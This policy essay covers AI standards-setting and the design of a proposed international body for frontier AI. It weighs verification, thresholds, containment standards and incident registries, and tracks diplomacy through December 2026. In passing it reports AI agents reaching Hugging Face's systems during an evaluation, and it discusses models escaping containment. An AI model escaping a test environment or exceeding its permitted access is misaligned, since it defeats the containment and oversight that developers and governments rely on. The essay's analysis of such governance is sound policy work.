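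Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, challenged this practice in Europe. In 2018 it and an Irish organisation, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on the safety of toys such as chemistry sets and one on a test for nickel. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, which sells the standards through its members. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

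On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law is. People may need to read a standard to check whether a product is lawful. The court therefore found that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the commercial interests.

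The Court did not decide whether anyone can hold copyright in a harmonised standard, so the right to read one does not clearly include the right to republish it. It also ruled on a request for access and did not order the Commission to put every standard online. Such requests can take months. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested JTC 21 documents, the Commission took from 12 May to 28 August 2025 to reply that it did not hold them.

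Anjinho pointed out in April that it is also unclear whether the public has a right to see drafts, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that the ruling applies to a standard only once its reference is in the Official Journal. On that reading, the public has had a right to see EN 18286 since 14 October 2026 but has no right to see the unfinished standards on bias and risk. Outsiders can see and comment on a draft only during its public Enquiry.

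In late 2024 ISO and IEC sued the European Commission in the General Court over its decision to release European standards that reproduce their texts. The dispute matters for AI because more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing at the time closely resembled international ones.

Standards bodies argue that sales pay for the work. They don't pay the experts, but they do pay secretaries, editors and translators. If standards were free, members would have to pay higher fees, which large companies could afford most easily. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, gives its standards away and relies mainly on members' fees. But the European Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, it thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate it. Free publication may therefore need public money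 to avoid giving companies more influence.

### The size of a screw and the acceptable level of bias

Industry's technical knowledge is a good reason to let it write many standards. A metric screw 6 mm across normally moves forward 1 mm with each turn. A slightly different figure would have worked nearly as well, as long as everyone used it. Makers and buyers both want the screw to fit the nut, and anyone with a gauge can check the fit. Some screw standards also contain safety judgements, such as how much load a bolt must bear, but makers and buyers both have reason to want a bolt that holds.

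Tests for acceptable bias can conflict. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and that 500 of the men and 300 of the women have the required qualification. Software that selects exactly those 800 people treats every qualified applicant alike. But it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, so the women's rate is 60% of the men's. American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 80% without rejecting any qualified men, the software would have to select 100 women who lack the qualification.

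A statistician can calculate both measures of fairness but cannot say which should prevail, or whether the employer should have required the qualification at all. Job applicants would suffer most from a bad answer, but they are not on the committee and may never learn why the software rejected them. The committee does include the software's developers, who have a financial interest in the measure that is cheapest to satisfy. Standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make such judgements about fundamental rights, as Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* before the committee had begun most of its work for the AI Act.

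Under the Commission's assessment criteria, a harmonised standard should avoid interpreting the law but be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. This makes the drafters' position harder, because the committee would be interpreting the law if it set an acceptable level of bias, and leaving room for arbitrary choices if it let each company choose a level. Lawmakers created this dilemma by requiring the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable" without saying how much risk that is.

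EU toy law divides the work better. Lawmakers set the maximum amount of lead that may escape from a toy, and a harmonised standard describes how to measure it. Chemists who work for toy companies can then help design the test without setting the limit.

### Remedies for an AI agency

The founders of an AI agency could adopt several remedies at once, since each deals with a different fault:

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would not solve |
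|---|---|---|
| Political decisions on risk levels | Companies would not help decide how much harm is acceptable | Test methods could still favour some companies |
| Disclosure of affiliations and clients | Readers could see which interests the drafters represent | Companies would still have more experts |
| Free publication | Anyone could read and criticise the rules | Someone would have to replace the income from sales |
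| Paid places for public-interest experts | Civil society and poorer countries could take part | Companies would still know more about their own models |

Making risk levels a political decision would do the most good. The agency's governing board could decide, for example, that developers must not release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Specialists, including some from the companies, would then write the tests. The political and technical decisions would be harder to separate than they are for lead in toys, because the danger of an AI model has no unit of measurement. The specialists would have to decide what counts as substantial help, and they could hide a lenient judgement in a technical definition. They should therefore give the board a short statement of each such choice and its likely effect, and the board should approve each choice separately.

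Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The agency could publish each drafter's employer, recent clients and written comments, while letting people speak in meetings without attribution. Some consultants would leave rather than name their clients. The agency would lose some expertise, but it would no longer depend on advice from people with undisclosed interests.

Free publication should be easier for a new agency than for ISO, because the agency would not start out depending on sales. It is harder when the agency's rules refer to somebody else's standard. The agency could then pay for a licence that lets everyone read the text, or write its own version. It should do one or the other before making the standard binding.

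The cost of paid places depends on how much time the work takes. Suppose the agency funds 30 experts for 60 days a year at €800 a day, and sends each of them to four meetings at €1,500 a trip:

- Fees: 30 × 60 × €800 = €1.44 million
- Travel: 30 × 4 × €1,500 = €180,000
- Total: €1.62 million a year

That would be 1.6% of an agency's budget of €100 million a year. If Giorgi is right that the work is a full-time job, the total for 220 days a year would be about €5.5 million, more than the EU now gives its four organisations for all their work on standards.

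An independent panel could choose the experts by open competition and reserve perhaps a third of the places for poorer countries. The experts would have to give up industry clients during their term. Company representatives would still outnumber them in many meetings, so the agency should publish a written answer to every objection the experts raise.

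## Testing a proposed AI institution against the objections

The September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models proposes an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The proposal is a good test of these design choices because the one-page statement specifies the institution's tasks but very little of its design.

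### What the Call settles

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland covers some of the choices that the founders of an AI institution would face, but only in outline:

| Choice | What the signatories settled | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Standards, verification and meetings of states about frontier models | Whether the institution would also share benefits or cover military AI |
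| Access | Companies should give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks" | Who qualifies, what is sufficient, and whether the institution itself could demand access |
| Enforcement | A meeting of states | Any penalty, and who would apply it |
| Control by members | UN members would explore the idea | Membership, seats, votes and budget |
| Assessment | Companies should accept independent evaluation | Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold |
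| Rule-writing | The institution could set standards | Who would draft them, whether they would bind anyone and how they would change |

The sponsors deliberately left the institution's form open. According to the Greek site infocom.gr, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hopes that the United States and China will join and thinks some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. The organisers also decided not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development, which gives both governments less to object to. But nobody can yet tell whether the institution would avoid the older bodies' faults, because most of those faults come from details that the Call leaves out.

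The signatories chose a better mandate than the IAEA's founders did. They want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but they ask governments and regional organisations to provide that access, so the new institution would have no duty to promote the technology it was checking. Developing countries may not accept this division of work. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, recalls that some governments suspected talk of safety was a way to keep the technology from them, and feared something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*). She now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety.

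Verification is much less clear. An institution that "enables" verification might send its own inspectors, or it might only publish test methods or approve private auditors. The signatories also ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but only national law, perhaps under a treaty, can make a test mandatory.

The signatories want developers to test models before deployment, but this also leaves a gap, because incidents can happen during the tests. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in July during an evaluation. More testing before release would not have prevented this, but rules on how developers contain a model while they train and test it might have.

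The Call's most serious omission is that it gives nobody the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the member governments decide, the developer's government will take part and may try to protect the company. If the developer decides, it can avoid a meeting by interpreting its test results generously.

### One warning in two designs

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. This crosses the institution's cyber threshold, so the developer reports it. In one design, every UN member belongs to the institution, which acts only by consensus. In the other, the institution has about 30 member countries, including the developer's own. They have agreed in advance which test results trigger which steps, and the institution employs its own evaluators.

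The numbers of days below are illustrative assumptions. The tests themselves take equally long in both designs.

| Step | Universal body | Smaller body |
|---|---|---|
| The report reaches the body | 14 | 2 |
| The body decides to examine the model and picks evaluators | 37 | 1 |
| The evaluators get access | 30 | 4 |
| The evaluators test the model | 14 | 14 |
| The body settles its finding | 45 | 5 |
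| States meet | 30 | 7 |
| States agree on precautions | 40 | 7 |
| **Total** | **210** | **40** |

In the universal body, the developer reports to its government, which reviews the report before passing it on. The members must then agree that the matter deserves examination and decide which countries' experts will carry it out. The developer's government negotiates the terms of access. After the experts finish, the members review the finding and decide when to meet and what to do. Testing takes only 7% of the 210 days.

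Even the 210-day timeline is possible only if no member holds out. Members have to reach consensus on the examination, the finding, the meeting and the precautions. If each of these four decisions had an independent 80% chance of passing, all four would pass only 41% of the time. The most likely objector is the government of the developer's country, which could stop the process at the start by denying that there is anything to examine.

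In the smaller body, the developer reports to the staff and to its own government at the same time. Evaluators are on call and have access under a standing agreement. They publish the finding on their own authority, with the developer's reply attached, and publication automatically triggers a meeting. Governments have to choose only at the last step, when they might ask the developer to limit the model to companies that defend networks until those companies have had time to prepare.

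The smaller body cannot work as intended if the developer's government refuses to cooperate. That government could order the company to keep the evaluators out, or reject the precautions, and no other member could stop a release in that country. If the United States were not a member, an American developer would have no duty to report. The other governments could still meet to consider public evidence, but they would know less and could act only in their own markets.

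The difference in time matters because AI is improving quickly. If the length of the tasks that leading models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have more than tripled by the time the universal body finishes, and competitors may have released similar models. After 40 days, it will have grown by about a quarter.

Most of the time saved comes from the automatic steps, so a fast institution does not have to be small. A universal body with the same triggers and staff might need another ten days to gather more governments, for a total of about 50. The IAEA's Board is small and votes by majority, but it was not quick in Iran's latest case because its members could choose when to act.

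Governments would still have to settle their disagreements beforehand, when they negotiated the thresholds for the triggers, and 193 governments would probably take much longer over that than 30. The advantage is that they would negotiate before anyone knew which company or country would cross a threshold first.

Even 40 days may be too long for the people who defend computer networks. A Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack was now under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The staff should warn national cyber defence teams as soon as they receive a credible report, without waiting for their own tests. A false alarm would create some unnecessary work for those teams, but a late warning could leave a hospital or a power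 grid exposed.

Many countries could do little with an early warning. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to such incidents, while low-income countries have only six. An institution that promised early warnings would have to help poorer members act on them, or work with another body that did.

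Both designs also depend on the developer to run the test and report the result. A company has a reason to put off the test if it expects a positive result to delay its product. The founding text should require specific tests at fixed points in training and before release, so that a company that skipped one would break a rule even if nobody knew what the model could do.

### What each choice gives up

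#### Wide membership or speed

A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had no part in seven major initiatives on AI governance (Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Most of them were developing countries. A small institution would again give these countries rules written by others, and some of them might join China's organisation instead. A universal institution would have no chance of agreeing on thresholds soon.

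The founders could limit the damage by separating the thresholds from the warnings. A group of willing countries could agree on the thresholds and admit any other country that accepted the same access for evaluators, while every UN member received the warnings. The group would lose the authority to speak for the whole world, and countries outside it could still rightly complain that they had no vote on the thresholds. But they would be better protected than if everyone waited for universal agreement.

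#### Independence or governments' commitment

If the staff publish a finding without government approval, no government can weaken it, but a government that had no part in the finding can more easily disown it. Approval by members would, at least in theory, commit them to the result, though the United States left the IPCC despite such approval.

Governments could approve the thresholds and test methods in advance, and the evaluators would then report the result. A government that had accepted a threshold would find it awkward to call that threshold meaningless when one of its own companies crossed it. This gives up a political check on the evaluators, who will sometimes be wrong, so the developer should have a few days to point out errors but no power to delay publication further. The staff should also correct mistakes publicly.

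#### Open reports or secrecy

Publishing a full account of how a model broke into a network would help outside experts check the finding, but it would also help attackers and could reveal the developer's methods to competitors. If the agency kept the account secret, other countries would have to trust its staff, as they now have to trust the unpublished tests of the US government's testing centre.

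The staff could write two versions of the report. The public version would give the threshold, the kind of test, the number of attempts and successes, the evaluators' names and any disagreement among them. The confidential version would contain the attack and go to the people who can fix the weakness. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the agency could wait a similar time before publishing the details of the attack.

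The agency would still have to choose who received the confidential version. If all 193 governments received it, some might use it to attack others, but restricting it to trusted members would leave the rest exposed for longer. The agency should probably send it first to the makers of the affected software, who can protect users in every country by releasing a fix. This would treat members less equally but reduce the risk of a leak.

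#### One agency or several

At a summit in Barbados in November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he wanted to strengthen national approaches without assuming a single model for every country, and to make countries' assessments easier to compare (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). Governments would find this easier to accept than a central agency. Several bodies are also harder to disable than one, because if a member stops funding one of them, the others can keep working.

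Dividing the work among several organisations would make action slower and less certain. Suppose that, in the scenario, one organisation received the developer's report, another tested the model and a third called the meeting. If each of the two handovers took 15 days, the smaller body's 40 days would become 70. Each organisation could also claim that another was responsible. The tasks that follow directly from a warning therefore belong in one organisation. Scientific assessment and benefit-sharing can stay elsewhere, since they rarely depend on a decision within days.

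### The case against a new institution

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the Call's signatories have misidentified the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that governments are losing control of the companies that make AI rather than of the technology, according to the Swiss site cash.ch. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, he says, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. The EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer break-ins, and by making developers liable for damage. He believes the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end their irresponsible behaviour.

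He is right about the time. The IAEA opened about three years and eight months after Eisenhower proposed it, which was quick for an international agency. At the same pace, an institution proposed in September 2026 would open in May 2030. Other efforts have gone much worse. UN discussion of autonomous weapons began in 2013, according to Dwan, and governments have just extended their talks to 2028 (Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*). In 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, asked for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026 (Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*). With a few weeks left before that deadline, governments have produced only non-binding statements.

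Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, believes the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act already has much of what diplomats would spend years negotiating. It imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models, including a duty to report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine those that break the rules.

Vadim Kozyulin, the researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's academy, doubts that any institution could control the spread of AI. He told Lenta.ru that a comprehensive ban would be difficult to verify, that states may keep their most advanced work secret, that AI has very many users, and that developers can build it into many kinds of system. He also considers the Pentagon's attitude important because American officers know how hard AI would be to control.

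Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in 2024 that rivalry between states and the poor condition of existing international institutions would prevent governments from creating a strong central body. They proposed instead to strengthen the loose network of organisations already working on AI by coordinating them better and giving them more capacity. A network can adapt one part at a time and continue when one member fails. Governments that put their diplomatic effort into a new agency may fail to create it and leave the network no better.

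#### Weighing the objections

Spielkamp's argument is a good reason to enforce existing law immediately, but a weaker reason to stop negotiating, because regulators and prosecutors can act while diplomats talk. The main danger is that governments will use the negotiations as an excuse to put off national rules.

Existing law also has limits that he does not discuss. Laws against computer break-ins usually require intent, and a prosecutor may be unable to show that anybody at a company intended what an AI agent did. Compensation would be easier to obtain in theory, because a court can often award it without proof of intent. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank there. But a court in Barbados would struggle to collect money from a company with no property in the country. So victims in small countries would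 need an international agreement even if liability replaced inspections.

Virkkunen may be right about Europe, but the AI Act does not reach models that stay in laboratories outside the EU. An accident can start in those laboratories, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The Commission also has no general duty to share with Kenya or Barbados what developers tell it.

Kozyulin's objection is correct for models that anyone can download, since no institution could recall every copy. It is less persuasive for duties that apply to a handful of developers before release. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their argument covers companies whose governments have accepted such constraints, but not secret government laboratories, where Kozyulin's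 objection is more persuasive.

The objection from Roberts and his colleagues is harder to answer, because much of the network they describe already exists. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 met AI executives in France, all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a UN agency held a separate AI summit (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026)). Governments already have places to discuss AI. National institutes can test models, the UN's scientific panel can assess the evidence, and ISO can write a reporting format.

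In this scenario, no developer would have to report its model to any body in the network for the benefit of other countries, and none of those bodies would have to call a meeting. Britain's AI Security Institute was left out of testing an Anthropic model before its release, and no international body could insist on access. Instead of founding an agency, governments could sign an agreement that gave the existing institutes standing access to models and specified what would trigger a meeting. That might be quicker, but each institute would still answer to its own government, so other countries would have less reason to trust its findings than an agency's.

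#### What the scientists asked for

The scientists' open letter of October 2026 addresses some of these objections because it proposes much less than an IAEA for AI. It calls only for containment standards for systems with advanced cyber abilities and a registry of serious incidents.

Containment standards would address the gap in the Call, since they apply while a developer is still testing a model. Compliance with them is also easier to verify than a model's capabilities. Without knowing everything the model can do, an inspector can check whether the computers used for a dangerous test are connected to the internet, who can change the network settings, and whether someone outside the project keeps the logs. A model might still escape in a way the drafters did not foresee, but they could use each reported escape to revise the standard.

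A registry would need only a small staff, and many governments could use it. Guterres wants countries to share information about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Reports of near misses are especially useful because near misses are probably more common than serious incidents, and other developers can correct the same weakness before it causes harm.

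The registry would conflict with the punishments that Spielkamp proposes. An engineer will hesitate to report an incident if the report could send an executive to prison. Some aviation reporting schemes deal with this by keeping names confidential and protecting people who come forward. An AI registry could bar prosecutors from using a report as evidence while leaving them free to investigate the incident in other ways. Concealing a serious incident would be an offence under national law. Some companies would escape punishment, but other developers would learn about more failures.

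The letter doesn't show that most researchers favour such a body, because only those who agreed had a reason to sign. Its signatories also know more about AI than about negotiating treaties. Their proposal would do nothing to stop people misusing a model after its release, and the United States would still have to let inspectors into American laboratories. But governments could probably agree on a containment standard and a registry sooner than on inspections of every large training run. They could also place the work in an existing organisation, which would answer part of the objection from Roberts and his colleagues.

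### The diplomacy up to December 2026

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). But the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, took opposite positions at a Security Council meeting that month. According to the Russian site CNews, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations, while China called for limits and close cooperation. China's ambassador accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly.

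Berliner Zeitung noted that the United States and China have also set up an AI hotline. A hotline could help them prevent a misunderstanding during an incident, but it gives other countries no information and no say.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He wants it to cover safety tests, standards and reports of serious incidents. He has also proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the hosts' final declaration named no donors. The hosts did not seek a treaty, and there is no evidence that the United States or China has made any commitment.

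Participants at the meeting suggested what developing countries might receive in return for supporting safety rules. According to Xinhua, they proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips, paid for by governments, companies and philanthropies. Mottley also wants to be able to switch off an AI system that her government has bought. Buyers could demand this in a contract without any new institution, although a small country would have more bargaining power if many others demanded the same term.

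France is pursuing a route that depends less on the UN. President Emmanuel Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris call by the time of the Bridgetown summit. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). This resembles jurisdictional certification, except that the condition would apply to companies rather than countries. Such a condition could pressure American developers even if their government stayed out, but only if the signatories were willing to exclude a popular model.

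The day after the summit, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution about the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Reported abstentions range from 42 to 47. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to the Russian site 72news.ru.

Several supporters of the September Call were on the losing side. Norway, one of the Call's two sponsors, voted against the draft. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland said on behalf of the EU that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed the substance. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. The result suggests how hard it would be to write an AI institution's founding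 text in the Assembly, although these countries were not voting on whether to create one. Decisions on the UN budget need two-thirds of the votes for and against, which would have been 91 of the 136 in this case.

Zambia abstained, saying that poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue, EconoTimes reported. A universal body will in practice exclude these countries if their delegates cannot afford to come.

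The full General Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December. It also plans to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, where the Call's sponsors could begin to settle the details they left open. Neither meeting is likely to create an institution. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and Mediafax reported that he would advise his successor to give particular attention to controlling AI. The second Global Dialogue follows in May 2027, six months before Guterres's deadline for the framework.
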